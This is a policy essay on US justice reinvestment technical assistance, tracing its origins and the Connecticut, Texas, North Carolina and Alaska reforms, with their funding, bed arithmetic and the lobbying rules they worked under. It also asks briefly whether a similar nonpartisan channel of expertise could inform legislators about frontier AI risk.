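# Justice reinvestment technical assistance as a nonpartisan channel of policy expertise, and whether it could work for AI risk

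## Justice reinvestment: origins, organisations and money

In justice reinvestment, a government changes the policies that fill its prisons, spends less on them, and puts part of the savings into other ways of reducing crime. The approach spread in the United States mainly through technical assistance, which is free outside help that a government requests and a funder pays for. The help covers data analysis, policy options, drafting, support for meetings and advice on carrying out a new law. From the mid-2000s The Pew Charitable Trusts, a philanthropic organisation, worked with the Council of State Governments (CSG) Justice Center and other partners to send analysts and policy staff to states that wanted to slow prison growth. Dozens of states then passed laws, under both Republican and Democratic leaders.

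The US prison population grew from about 200,000 in the early 1970s to 1.3 million in 2003 and peaked at 1.6 million around 2007, according to *Justice Reinvestment*, a review of the field (Sabol and Baumann, 2019). Much of the increase came from laws of the 1980s and 1990s that set mandatory minimum sentences, imposed very long terms for a third serious offence ("three strikes") and made prisoners serve most of their sentence before release. The population also rose because many released prisoners went back for breaking the rules of their supervision, such as by missing an appointment or failing a drug test, rather than for a new crime.

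Then the recession of 2001 to 2003 squeezed state budgets. The Pew Charitable Trusts wrote in *A Boost for Public Safety* that by 2005 states were spending $55 billion a year on corrections and had just made severe cuts elsewhere. Officials who would not have risked looking soft on crime in the 1990s now had a financial reason to ask whether prison was worth the money.

### The idea of 2003

The term comes from Susan Tucker and Eric Cadora's *Justice Reinvestment* (2003), a short paper for the Open Society Institute, George Soros's foundation, where both worked on life after prison. They pointed out that prisoners came from a small number of poor neighbourhoods, and that in parts of Brooklyn the state was spending a million dollars a year to imprison the residents of a single block. Imprisoning 387 people from The Hill, a neighbourhood of New Haven, Connecticut, cost $20 million a year. Nearly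 all of them would come home, and nationally two-thirds of released prisoners returned to prison. Tucker and Cadora asked whether officials given $20 million to make The Hill safe would choose to spend all of it on imprisonment.

They proposed finding the unproductive spending in the corrections budget, setting aside and protecting a portion of it, and spending that portion on schools, clinics, housing, parks and jobs in the neighbourhoods the prisoners came from.

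Tucker and Cadora also wanted to change who decided. A county usually pays for its own drug treatment or job training, while the state pays for prison, so prison is cheaper for the county. They proposed giving local governments the money the state would have spent on imprisoning their residents, and charging them for each person they still sent to prison. Their model was Deschutes County, Oregon, which made such an arrangement for young offenders in 1997 and cut the number in state custody by 72 percent within a year. This result covers only juveniles in one county, and there was no comparison group.

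### Connecticut, 2004

Practical work had begun before the paper appeared. In January 2003 the Council of State Governments (CSG), a nonpartisan membership body of state officials, delivered the first *Building Bridges* report (2003) to the Connecticut legislature. William Dyson and Michael Lawlor, who chaired the Appropriations and Judiciary committees, had commissioned it. A year later they asked for an update, *Building Bridges* (2004), which Cadora worked on with the researchers James Austin and Michael Jacobson. Cadora's maps showed prison spending by town and, within Hartford and New Haven, by neighbourhood.

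The state's prisons then held about 2,000 more people than they had room for. Legislators received a list of six policy changes, with estimates of how many beds each would free and how much money it would save. *Building Bridges Revisited* (Thompson, 2014) reproduced the list ten years later. For instance, cutting prison admissions for breaking probation rules by a quarter would free 488 beds and save $8.9 million. All six changes together would free 2,678 beds and save $48.9 million.

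The state Senate passed the bill 36 to 0. According to CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Connecticut*, the law set up programmes to cut returns to prison for rule violations by at least 20 percent, and required timely parole hearings and a state plan for people leaving prison. About $13 million went into services. Only $1 million of new money was for pilot projects in the cities Cadora had mapped, and it paid for temporary housing. Michael Thompson, who directed the CSG Justice Center, described the neighbourhood spending as "not a game-changer". The prison population's long decline began only after it reached a record in 2007.

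### Texas, 2007

Texas had the second-highest incarceration rate in the country and was known for harsh punishment. In January 2007 the Legislative Budget Board, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal staff, forecast that the state would be 17,332 prison beds short by 2012. Building enough prisons to cover the shortfall would have cost at least $2 billion, according to the CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009). For the 2008–2009 budget alone, the prison department asked for $523 million in additional operating money, plus bonds to build new prisons.

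Two committee chairs had already asked the CSG Justice Center for help: Senator John Whitmire, a Democrat, and Representative Jerry Madden, a Republican. The federal Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA) and Pew paid for the work. The analysts broke the prison population down by admissions and length of stay to find which policies were making it grow, an exercise known as driver analysis. CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment State Brief* on Texas, from 2007, lists three causes:

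- Courts were sending 18 percent more people to prison from probation than in 1997, although the number under supervision had fallen by 3 percent.
- Earlier budget cuts had closed treatment programmes, and more than 2,000 people were waiting for a place.
- The parole board was approving fewer releases than its own guidelines recommended. Had it followed them, another 2,252 people might have left prison in 2005.

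Whitmire and Madden, chairs from different parties, called a rare joint hearing of both chambers and asked the Center to propose policy options. The Center, an outside organisation, supplied the diagnosis and the options, and the legislature's own Budget Board staff produced the official estimates of how the options would affect the prison population. Both chairs put their names to the plan. Whitmire argued from cost, warning that without a change "we will be building prisons forever and ever". Madden spoke of treating people's problems so that they could return as productive citizens.

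In May 2007 the legislature passed a $241 million package in place of the prisons. It paid for 4,500 beds in facilities meant to keep people out of prison or help them move out of it, and for 5,200 places in treatment programmes. These included 1,400 beds in secure short-stay centres for people who had broken the rules of probation or parole, 800 drug treatment beds for people on probation and 3,000 outpatient places. The legislature also authorised bonds for three new prisons, but construction could start only if the programmes fell short and the Budget Board decided the prisons were needed.

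The CSG Justice Center described the $241 million as money that would otherwise have gone to prisons. The shift was smaller according to the Center's own budget table, because the department had already requested $95 million for such programmes. The Center estimated savings of $210.5 million, or $444 million if Texas never built the three prisons, both measured against the department's request. These savings are averted costs, meaning spending that officials expected but that did not happen, and actual operating spending rose by $457 million above the baseline.

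Over the next two years the prison population grew by 529 people, far fewer than the 5,141 the Budget Board had forecast. The CSG Justice Center gave much of the credit to the new programmes. Austin and nine other researchers and advocates disagreed in *Ending Mass Incarceration*. The group included Cadora and Tucker, who had coined the term "justice reinvestment". They argued that the forecast had been wrong from the start because it assumed that admissions would keep climbing and ignored new parole guidelines. Once the Board corrected both errors, they wrote, its forecast showed no growth even without the package. Only 309 of the 1,400 short-stay beds were in use by January 2009, which gives their objection some weight, since that part of the package can have had little effect by then.

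### Who pays, who assists and who evaluates

Foundations funded the early projects, first the Open Society Institute and then Pew, with some federal grants. As the work grew, a few organisations took on fairly stable roles.

| Organisation | What it is | Part in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| The Pew Charitable Trusts | Philanthropic and research organisation | Funded the help, and gave some of it through its public safety performance project |
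| CSG Justice Center | Criminal justice arm of the Council of State Governments | Assists states |
| Crime and Justice Institute | Division of the nonprofit Community Resources for Justice | Assists states |
| Vera Institute of Justice | Nonprofit that works with governments on justice reform | Helped states carry out and monitor new laws, under a federal grant |
| Bureau of Justice Assistance | Agency of the US Department of Justice | Funds and oversees the federal programme |
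| Urban Institute | Research organisation | Tracked and assessed results for BJA |
| Arnold Ventures | Philanthropy | Supports the programme and reviews states' requests with BJA and Pew |

The roles overlapped more than the table shows. The assistance providers also advised BJA on which states were ready for further grants. The Urban Institute guided the providers' work while measuring the results, under an agreement that let BJA review and approve the institute's activities. Sabol and Baumann described these duties as potentially conflicting. Most of the published figures on the programme come from the organisations involved in it.

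Pew began its public safety performance project in 2005. By the end of 2008, Kansas, Rhode Island and Arizona had joined Connecticut and Texas in passing justice reinvestment laws. In 2010 Congress appropriated a first $10 million, and BJA and Pew set up the Justice Reinvestment Initiative (JRI) as a joint public and private programme. Sabol and Baumann thought this arrangement was rare or even unique in the Department of Justice. Two bills to write such a grant programme into law never reached a floor vote, and the initiative was funded through appropriations instead.

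By Pew's count, 36 states changed their adult sentencing and corrections policies, 29 of them comprehensively. Pew began winding down its state work on adult prisons in 2017 and ended it in March 2020, but the federal programme continued. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative (JRI)* page, last changed in November 2023, lists the CSG Justice Center and the Crime and Justice Institute as the two providers, and still lists Pew and Arnold Ventures as supporters.

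Federal funding has since become less certain. CSG Justice Center's *Bipartisan Group of 33 Lawmakers Promote Continued Funding for the Justice Reinvestment* (2025) reported that members of Congress from both parties backed continued funding in May 2025. Two months later, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, reported the end of a $7.5 million JRI agreement with CSG, according to the federal awards database HigherGov. Yet BJA opened another round of JRI grants in May 2026. Govly's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative Grant for State, Local, and Tribal Governments* (2026) lists the round's stated purpose as helping governments reduce "inefficiencies and wasteful spending" in their justice systems.

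The CSG Justice Center was still promoting the initiative to states in February 2026. It also works as a paid consultant, as it did for the Correctional Rehabilitation Task Force that South Dakota created by executive order in 2025. The task force adopted recommendations on 33 topics, all unanimously.

### From neighbourhoods to state budgets

Very little of the money reached places like The Hill. Texas gave $4.3 million to a programme that sends nurses to first-time mothers on low incomes. Kansas went furthest, planning to rebuild housing in the part of Wichita that sent the most people to prison, but shelved the plan after the 2008 financial crisis. Austin and colleagues traced how the providers' description of their method changed. It originally had four steps, including reinvesting in "high-stakes communities", but by 2012 it had three, and none mentioned these communities. Reinvestment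 had come to mean better probation, more treatment and, in some states, grants to the police.

Sabol and Baumann offer two explanations. First, the White House budget office was pressing agencies to fund programmes backed by evidence, and there was plenty of research on supervising and treating offenders but hardly any on rebuilding neighbourhoods through justice budgets. Second, the providers' experience was with state agencies, and one provider told researchers, "We're not community redevelopment experts."

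The potential savings were also small. Sabol and Baumann cite an estimate by the policy scholar Mark Kleiman that halving the prison population would save about $10 billion a year, roughly half of one percent of state spending, after paying for the extra treatment required. Avoiding a cost does not give a legislature new money to spend, and nothing obliges it to send an equal amount to a poor neighbourhood. Justice reinvestment became a narrower proposal to contain prison costs without increasing crime. This suited both parties, since conservatives could support the savings and liberals the smaller prisons. But many of the idea's first supporters no longer recognised it.

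### What technical assistance is, and what it is not

Lobbyists also bring expertise to legislators, but they work for a client with a stake in the result and usually arrive with a position on a bill. Under the JRI, an assistance provider comes only after leaders of all three branches of state government sign letters requesting help. The provider then works with a group of officials from both parties, who decide what to recommend.

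Think tanks choose their own questions and publish for anyone interested. A technical assistance provider works from the state's own records, including individual case records, which the state shares under a formal agreement. The provider reports first to the people who will have to defend the bill.

Justice reinvestment technical assistance most closely resembles the work of legislative staff, such as those at the Texas Budget Board. Those staff are permanent and answer to the legislature, whereas the assistance is temporary, costs the state nothing and also involves the courts and the executive. The assistance also depends on legislative staff. Without the Board's forecast, Whitmire and Madden would have had no official number on which to base their argument.

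In practice the same organisations did several of these things. Pew published research meant to change public opinion and enlisted conservative and liberal allies, some of whom campaigned for the reforms. Pew, CSG and the Urban Institute all gave testimony supporting the federal bills of 2010. CSG Justice Center's *2025 in Review* (2025) reports that the Center led efforts to get a bill on re-entry from prison through Congress. These organisations were therefore "nonpartisan" in that they would work with either party and start from the state's own data, though they did have views about how many people should be in prison. They also depended on the officials they advised. Austin and colleagues thought this access to officials gave the programme its influence but also limited how far it would push.

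The question for AI risk is whether this kind of assistance could give legislators of both parties expertise they trust on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. States already had to pay for prisons, and records showed what was driving the cost. An AI risk programme would need substitutes for both the existing cost and the records, or a way to work without them.

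## North Carolina's 2011 law: how an engagement worked, step by step

North Carolina changed its sentencing and probation laws in June 2011, when it had a Democratic governor and a newly elected Republican legislature. Only one legislator voted against the final version. By then the CSG Justice Center had been working in the state for more than a year. It took its steps in much the same order that *The Justice Reinvestment Initiative* (Harvell, Marcellin and colleagues, 2021), a guide for BJA, later set out for other states.

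### The request

An engagement begins with staff from an assistance provider assessing whether the state is ready. They talk to officials about prison trends, find out whether agencies have usable records and will share them, and judge whether a bill could pass. BJA and Pew then accept or refuse the state. A problem that one agency could fix alone, such as dividing up probation caseloads, does not qualify. This screening avoids wasted effort, but it also means the programme worked mostly in states whose leaders already wanted to act, so some of the laws that followed might have passed without it.

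The three branches of government make their request in a public letter. A CSG Justice Center handout lists the required signatories as the governor, the chief justice, the leaders of both legislative chambers and the head of the corrections department. The letter commits the signatories to a process and a timetable before anyone has seen the findings.

North Carolina's leaders requested technical assistance in 2009. CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in North Carolina* (2010) names Governor Beverly Perdue, Chief Justice Sarah Parker, the Democratic leaders of both chambers, and the Republican minority leaders, Phil Berger in the Senate and Paul Stam in the House. Judge Spainhour, who chaired the state's Sentencing and Policy Advisory Commission, joined the request. At the launch in April 2010, Stam said he was "eager to review the data", according to NC Metro Mayors.

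Seven months later the Republicans won both chambers. As Carolina Journal noted, work that began under Democratic majorities became law under Republican ones. Berger now led the Senate and Stam was House majority leader. Both had joined Democrats in asking for help in 2009, so the new majority took over a project its own leaders had requested rather than one that belonged only to its opponents.

### The working group

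The state then appoints a working group, which typically meets 4 to 10 times over 8 to 24 months. Members settle the aims at the first meeting, then spend one to three meetings on the analysis and testimony, one to three on possible policies, and one or two on agreeing on recommendations. The provider's staff prepare the material and help run the meetings.

North Carolina's group consisted of legislators, agency directors and court officials from both parties. Membership matters because legislators may reject changes to sentencing if no prosecutor helped shape them. In the guide, "consensus" means that most of the group supports the package, so no single member has a veto, and members can back the package while disliking parts of it.

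A group of workable size leaves many people out, so the provider's staff also travel to interview people. In North Carolina they met judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, probation officers, police, treatment providers, victims' advocates and the families of people with mental health or addiction problems. Some of what they heard would have been hard to find in a database. Probation officers said they could wait hours or even days for a court to hear a single violation. Some people on probation asked to go to prison instead, because the term was shorter and nobody supervised them afterwards. Police and prosecutors complained that repeat burglars didn't face a long sentence until their fourth felony (a serious crime).

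This last complaint led to a proposal for harsher penalties, even though the project was meant to contain prison growth. The proposal gave law enforcement something it wanted and made the package harder to attack as soft on crime.

### Finding what fills the prisons

The CSG Justice Center's analysts collected data from the prison department, the Sentencing Commission, the courts' administrative office, the health department and the FBI. In a typical engagement, they ask for 5 to 10 years of records on individuals. State agencies often study their own records, but an outside team can link records across agencies and follow people from arrest to release. Officials from each agency can check the part of the data they know.

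In April 2011, CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in North Carolina* reported that the state's prison population had grown by 29 percent since 2000, although reported crime had fallen. The analysis of what was driving this growth pointed to probation. In fiscal year 2009, 53 percent of people entering prison did so because a court had revoked their probation. Of those, 76 percent had broken probation rules but had no new conviction.

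Supervision was also poorly matched to risk. About a third of people with felony convictions on the stricter form of probation had a low risk of re-arrest, while a third of those on the lighter form had a moderate or high risk. More than 85 percent of people leaving prison had no supervision at all. Within three years, police re-arrested 51 percent of this unsupervised group, compared with 45 percent of those released under supervision. The analysts used this gap to argue for supervising everyone with a felony conviction, but it isn't enough to prove their case because the two groups had committed different kinds of crime.

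The report broke revocations down by county. It also mapped neighbourhoods in Greensboro, High Point and Raleigh, much as Cadora had mapped Hartford and New Haven. The maps showed that officers were supervising low-risk people while others came home from prison to the same streets unsupervised. Unlike Cadora, the report used its maps to argue for redeploying probation officers, with no plan to rebuild the neighbourhoods.

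### The arithmetic of prison beds

The number of people in prison on an average day depends on how many enter and how long they stay:

standing population = admissions per year × average stay in years

Suppose a hypothetical state imprisons 1,500 people a year for breaking probation rules and holds each of them for a year. They fill 1,500 × 1 = 1,500 beds. If a new law cuts the stay to three months, they fill 1,500 × 0.25 = 375 beds, which frees 1,125 beds even though the state sends just as many people to prison.

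Some of the saving can be lost because people who leave after three months go back to probation, where they can break the rules again. If 500 of them return for a second term, admissions rise to 2,000 a year. Those admissions fill 500 beds, so the law frees only 1,000.

North Carolina's figures fit the formula quite well. In the 2009 budget year, 15,976 people entered prison after courts revoked their probation, and about 12,100 of them had no new conviction. Those 12,100 typically stayed seven months, which implies about 7,100 beds. The state counted 6,803 such prisoners on 30 June 2009. At $41 a day each, they cost about $102 million a year.

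A three-month limit would reduce the number of beds needed to about 3,000, freeing about 4,000. The official estimate for the limit the legislature passed was lower, at 2,445 beds freed. Exceptions probably explain part of the difference, since the limit did not apply to people who committed a new crime or absconded (cut off contact with their probation officer).

The formula also shows which groups add less to the prison population than their admissions suggest. People convicted of misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime, made up almost a quarter of prison admissions. They stayed for about three months, so they made up only 4 percent of prisoners, about 1,600 on a given day.

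### The baseline and the forecast

To estimate what a reform would save, analysts need a baseline projection, a forecast of the prison population if no law changes. North Carolina already had an official one from its Sentencing Commission, a permanent state body. *Justice Reinvestment Act Implementation Evaluation Report 2026* (NC Sentencing and Policy Advisory Commission, 2026) lists a judge, an academic and a representative of the state's retail merchants among the commission's members. As in Texas, neither party had to rely on an outsider's estimate of the size of the problem.

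When the project started, the Commission expected 10,000 more prisoners by 2019, and building and running the extra prisons would have cost more than $2 billion. A year later, before anyone had introduced a bill, it expected about 3,900 more by 2020, at a cost of $378 million. This revision lowered the forecast by about 6,000 prisoners, more than the analysts expected the law itself to. Pew's *Public Safety in North Carolina* (2013) still cited the older forecast. Anyone who measured the law against that forecast would credit it with a drop that came before the law was passed.

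The working group's framework proposed eight policies, including letting officers impose up to three days in jail without a court hearing, concentrating supervision on people at high risk, and requiring supervision after prison for every felony. The report listed three more options separately: a 90-day limit on prison for breaking probation rules, longer supervision after prison for the most serious offenders, and keeping people convicted of misdemeanours out of state prisons.

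For the 2017 budget year, the report projected 43,220 prisoners with no change, 40,841 with the eight policies, and 37,963 with the three options added. The full package would mean 5,257 fewer prisoners, and more than half of that reduction would come from the three options, which were outside the main framework. The final law included all three options.

The legislature's own fiscal staff then priced the bill, using the Sentencing Commission's computer model of the prison population and the prison department's figures for probation officers. Their estimates for the 2015–2016 budget year appear in North Carolina General Assembly's *Legislative Fiscal Note* (2011):

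| Part of the bill | Change in prison beds | Extra probation officers | Yearly cost or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powers for probation officers | −1,500 | 100 | Saves $35.3 million |
| Supervision after prison for all felonies | +885 | 183 | Costs $36.1 million |
| New rules for habitual offenders, including repeat break-ins | +1,088 | none | Costs $30.2 million |
| 90-day limit for breaking probation rules | −2,445 | none | Saves $67.8 million |
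| Moving people with misdemeanours to county jails | −1,200 | none | Saves $33.3 million |
| Total | −3,172 | 283 | Saves $70.1 million |

The CSG Justice Center had projected 3,961 fewer prisoners for the same year, about a quarter more than the fiscal staff. The staff warned that exact estimates were impossible, and even their total may have been generous. The first row assumes that the prison department would meet its goal of cutting revocations by 20 percent. A 5 percent cut would free only 318 beds, bringing the total down to 1,990. The fourth row assumes no change in revocations, so it double-counts some of the beds in the first row. The 1,200 people in the fifth row would still be locked up, but in a county jail.

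This second estimate was valuable to legislators deciding whether to trust the outside experts. It came from the legislature's own staff, who openly reported that parts of the bill would increase the number of beds needed.

The remedies came only partly from the analysis. The assistance providers brought a fairly standard set of policies and used the state's data to identify which would matter most there. LaVigne, Bieler and colleagues (2014), in *Justice Reinvestment Initiative State Assessment Report*, found that revocations were driving prison growth in all 17 states they studied. Sixteen of these states adopted risk assessments, and 15 adopted a scale of sanctions for people who broke the rules of supervision.

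### Writing the bill and arguing for it

After House Bill 642 passed, CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in North Carolina* (2011) credited state legislators with translating the working group's policies into the bill. Two Republicans, David Guice and John Faircloth, sponsored it with two Democrats, Alice Bordsen and Earline Parmon. Its official title, given in UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 642 (2011-2012)* (2011), described the bill as carrying out "certain recommendations" of the project, wording that left the legislature free to choose among them.

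The sponsors made the public case for the bill, so nobody from the CSG Justice Center had to, and each party could describe it in its own terms. In a news release reproduced in North Carolina Department of Correction's *Justice Reinvestment Act introduced* (2011), Guice, a retired chief probation officer, argued that about 15,000 people a year who had been leaving prison with no supervision would now "know we are watching". Stam praised quick and certain punishment for breaking probation. Bordsen spoke of mental health care and job skills, and Parmon said that lower prison costs would free money for treatment. The headings promised less crime and longer terms for repeat break-ins but did not mention smaller prisons.

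County sheriffs had a reason to object, because the bill would send them people whom the state had been housing. The legislature therefore created a fund, financed by court fees, to pay jails that volunteered to take them, and asked the sheriffs' association to run it. If the fund ran short, the transfers would stop.

The bill passed its first House vote 107 to 9, with six Democrats and three Republicans voting no, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #655* (2011). On 15 June the Senate approved an amended version 50 to 0 and the House accepted it 115 to 1, according to LegiScan's *NC H642* (2011). Perdue signed it eight days later.

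Guice then briefed more than 25 congressional staff on the state's experience, by his own account in the Tryon Daily Bulletin's *Justice Reinvestment Act* (2011).

### Who may pay for which part

An assistance provider that helps with a bill comes close to lobbying, and US law treats the money differently depending on its source.

Federal grant rules generally bar recipients from using the money to influence state legislation. Harvell and colleagues write that under the JRI, federal funds do not pay for providers to draft bills or to advance them through talking points, testimony, bill summaries or opinion polls. Private money can pay for this work, which the guide presents as a benefit of joint funding. The guide also lists talking points, testimony and bill summaries among the things that providers often produce. An engagement could therefore include work on a bill if someone other than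 the federal government paid for that part.

Under tax law, a charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of what it does, and a private foundation pays a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying. Two exceptions in the tax code closely fit this kind of assistance.

The first is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Such work may reach a conclusion and even favour a bill, as long as it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The organisation must not distribute it only to people on one side, or use it to urge readers directly to contact their legislators.

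The second exception covers technical advice that a legislature, a committee or another government body requests in writing. One member's request is not enough, and the answer must be available to every member of the body that asked. The adviser may include opinions or recommendations if the body asked for them or if they relate directly to the material it requested. A request letter signed by legislative leaders might therefore serve a legal purpose as well as a political one, but a letter from individual leaders may not count as a request from the body, so a formal request from a committee would be safer.

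Pew had more freedom than a private foundation because it had become a public charity in 2004. It could lobby openly, within limits, as well as rely on the exceptions.

### Pew's allies and the claim of neutrality

Pew also funded coalitions of business, faith, crime-victim and conservative leaders to support reform. These leaders could reach legislators whom an analyst's data would not persuade. A Republican worried about a primary challenge might care more about the approval of a conservative leader or a crime victim than about a prison-bed forecast.

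It is hard to call the whole operation neutral, because Pew helped pay for the analysis, wanted a particular kind of policy, and paid people to help win support for it. A legislator who heard from the analysts and then from a local business group might think they were independent sources, when both had received money from Pew.

The funding does not make the analysis wrong. In North Carolina, the Sentencing Commission supplied the baseline and the legislature's staff estimated the cost, so Pew could not easily have shaped either. Pew could more easily have influenced which questions the analysts asked and which remedies they proposed. But the working group also added longer sentences for repeat break-ins, which were unlikely to be a priority for people who wanted fewer prisoners.

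Under the tax law, analysis can count as nonpartisan even if the people producing it favor an outcome. Legislators could reasonably trust the assistance to the extent that their own staff could check the numbers and they knew who was paying the advocates. The first condition clearly held in North Carolina. It is hard to tell how much the coalitions mattered there, since almost nobody opposed the bill.

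### Carrying out the law

Once a law has passed, the state can ask BJA for a second phase of help, which usually lasts two to three years. The provider helps agencies plan the changes, train staff and set up measures of progress. An oversight group of officials tracks the results. This phase gives officials of both parties some assurance that the people who promised savings will still be involved when problems appear.

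Few organisations replied when North Carolina first invited bids to run its new treatment programme. Officials worked with providers on a more gradual plan, and a second invitation drew bids from across the state. The corrections department held 27 meetings to explain the law to judges, prosecutors and others from 45 counties, according to CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in North Carolina* (2014). By then Guice, the bill's main sponsor, was running the state's prisons and probation service.

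The state increased funding, but by less than planned. It spent about $4 million more a year on community treatment, a 40 percent increase, while the April 2011 report had proposed $6.5 million. It also paid for 175 more probation and parole officers, although fiscal staff had estimated that it would need 283.

### What happened to the prisons

By 2014 the prison population had fallen by nearly 3,400, or 8 percent, and the state had closed 10 prisons. Revocations had dropped by half, from 15,118 in the 2011 budget year to 7,491 three years later. Treatment money was going mainly to people at high risk. CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment Performance Measures in North Carolina* (2016) reported that by the 2015 budget year the prison population was down 9.6 percent, and that 75 percent of people leaving prison after a felony received supervision, up from 16 percent in 2011.

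The law probably caused much of this decline, since revocations and misdemeanour admissions fell most and the law directly targeted both. But the prison population had started to fall in June 2011, six months before the main provisions took effect. By 2014 it was about 1,400 below the CSG Justice Center's forecast for the full package, so either the law worked better than expected or other factors contributed. In its early assessment, the Sentencing Commission cited previous reforms, demographic change and crime trends as well as the new law.

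Some of the improvement also reflects changes in where the state held people and how it counted them. Misdemeanour admissions to prison fell from more than 9,700 to about 3,300 a year largely because county jails took these people instead. The 2011 budget bill had already closed four prisons and a diagnostic centre on the assumption that jails would do so. When someone goes to prison for 90 days for breaking probation rules and then returns to probation, the state does not count this as a revocation, although it would have been one before 2011.

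The savings figures also need care. In 2011 the CSG Justice Center forecast savings of $560 million by 2017, with $267 million in averted costs and $293 million in reduced spending. In the Center's November 2014 report, BJA's director wrote that the state had already "saved or averted" the full $560 million, though the forecast period had more than two years left. The report also has a firmer figure of $48 million saved in the 2014 budget year by closing prisons.

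Conservatives and progressives both liked the results. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative association of state legislators, praised the law in *Justice Reinvestment North Carolina Better Than Projected*. Bill Rowe of the North Carolina Justice Center, a progressive advocacy group unconnected with the CSG Justice Center, told the public radio station WUNC (2014) that it was "a positive development."

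Rowe's organisation, the North Carolina Justice Center, later became more critical in *The Budget Story*, which argued that the state had put most of about $544 million in savings into supervision and left programmes for people returning from prison short of money. Much of that sum was avoided costs rather than cash, but the complaint about priorities is still fair because far more of the actual new money went to probation officers than to help with housing or work.

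The law has lasted. The NC Sentencing and Policy Advisory Commission's *2026 JRA Quick Facts* (2026) shows a 24 percent drop in the number of people under community supervision from 2016 to 2025. Revocation rates are far lower after 15 years, according to Markham's *News Roundup* (2026), a review for the University of North Carolina's School of Government. But the people still on probation are increasingly at high risk of reoffending, and the short jail stays and 90-day prison terms that the law introduced have had mixed results for some of them.

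## Alaska: a 2016 reform repealed in 2019

Alaska went through much the same steps as North Carolina, with technical assistance from Pew's public safety performance project. Governor Bill Walker, an independent, signed the resulting law, Senate Bill 91 (SB 91), on 11 July 2016. His successor signed a law repealing most of it on 8 July 2019.

### The commission and Pew

The effort began in the legislature, before Pew became involved. Around 2013 Johnny Ellis, a Democrat in the Senate minority, found the website of Right on Crime, a Texas group that makes a conservative case for using prison less. He took its arguments to two Republican senators, John Coghill and Fred Dyson, and helped bring in Jerry Madden, who had co-led the Texas reform of 2007. Their first bill passed both chambers unanimously, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *How Alaska's big criminal justice reform law came to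 be* (2017), and created the Alaska Criminal Justice Commission in 2014. The commission's 13 members included judges, legislators, a police lieutenant, the attorney general, the public defender and a victims' advocate.

In April 2015, leaders of all three branches of state government asked Pew and BJA for help. Four Pew staff members studied probation and parole data and more than 300 case files, and interviewed lawyers, court officials and mental health workers. The full commission met seven times and held five public hearings. The Alaska Criminal Justice Commission's *Justice Reinvestment Report* (2015) credits Pew with the analysis except where it cites someone else.

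By then, falling oil prices had left the state with a deficit of $3 billion to $4 billion. In September the Senate president and the House speaker, both Republicans, asked the commission for three packages that would stop prison growth, cut the prison population by 15 percent, and cut it by 25 percent, respectively. The commission left out the two milder packages and sent a single set of 21 unanimous recommendations, which it expected to cut the population by 21 percent by 2024. Legislators who wanted to start with something smaller therefore had no ready-made alternative. Taylor Winston, who headed the state's Office of Victims' Rights, later complained that supporters had insisted on passing everything at once.

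### What was filling the prisons

Alaska has almost no county jails, so the state pays to hold people awaiting trial as well as people serving sentences. Pew's driver analysis found that people awaiting trial accounted for most of the growth in the number of people held. Their number rose 81 percent, from 817 in 2005 to 1,479 in 2014. The number serving sentences grew by only 14 percent, and the number held for breaking probation or parole rules by 15 percent.

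People charged with a nonviolent felony waited in jail for an average of 44 days in 2014, up from 24 in 2005. State law already favoured releasing defendants on a promise to return to court, or on bail they would owe only if they broke the conditions of their release. Yet in a sample of court files, judges had released only 12 percent of defendants on a promise alone, and 52 percent stayed in jail until their cases ended.

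Felony sentences had also lengthened, and nearly two-thirds of released prisoners returned to prison within three years. The baseline projection was for another 1,416 prisoners by 2024, at a cost of at least $169 million. Alaska had just spent $240 million on a new prison.

### From recommendations to law

Legislators held more than 50 hearings and changed the package a good deal. *Justice Reinvestment in Alaska* (Rosengart 2017) traces what happened to each part.

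| Subject | Commission's recommendation | SB 91 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Base it on a risk score, not on ability to pay | Adopted, with release mandatory for many lower-level charges |
| Lowest class of felony (class C), nonviolent | Police normally issue a citation instead of arresting | Police may issue a citation |
| First conviction for a class C felony | Probation as the normal sentence | Adopted |
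| Value at which theft becomes a felony | Raise from $750 to $2,000 | Raised to $1,000 |
| First two thefts under $250 | No jail | Adopted |
| Possessing heroin, methamphetamine or cocaine | Misdemeanour, with no jail for the first two convictions | Adopted |
| Breaking probation or parole rules | Up to 3, 5 and then 10 days in prison | Adopted |
| Sex offenders who complete treatment | Up to a third off the sentence | Left out |

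Police objections weakened the proposal on citations, and small businesses fought the higher theft threshold. Coghill, the bill's sponsor, argued for leaving out the sex offence proposal because he thought the subject needed to be handled separately.

In May 2016 the House passed the bill 28 to 10 and the Senate 14 to 5. Republicans, who controlled both chambers, split on the bill. Only one Democrat, Representative Andy Josephson, voted no. He was a former prosecutor and objected that it would shorten sentences for some violent crimes.

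With these changes, the prison population was forecast to fall by 13 percent instead of 21 percent. The state expected to save $380 million over ten years, made up of $169 million in averted costs and $211 million in net savings. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Applauds Alaska Leaders for Comprehensive Public Safety Reform* (2016) reported that $98 million over six years would go into treatment, pretrial supervision, violence prevention and victim services.

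The baseline was already out of date. According to *The Alaska Criminal Justice Commission and Criminal Justice Change in Alaska* (DiPietro, Carns and Brossmer, 2022), the prison population had fallen from 5,267 in July 2014 to 4,654 by the end of June 2016, before Walker signed the bill. A year later it was 4,214, lower than the level forecast for 2024. The law may have contributed to the second drop, but it can't explain the first. The estimate of $169 million in averted costs assumed the prison population would keep growing, when it was already falling.

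### Amendment and repeal

The commission itself asked for changes within six months. After hearing from police and the public, it made 14 new recommendations in January 2017, most of them revisions to SB 91. Coghill introduced SB 54, which the Senate passed 19 to 1 in April. The Senate version allowed up to a year in prison for a first-time class C felony, allowed jail again for small thefts, and made it a crime again to violate conditions of release.

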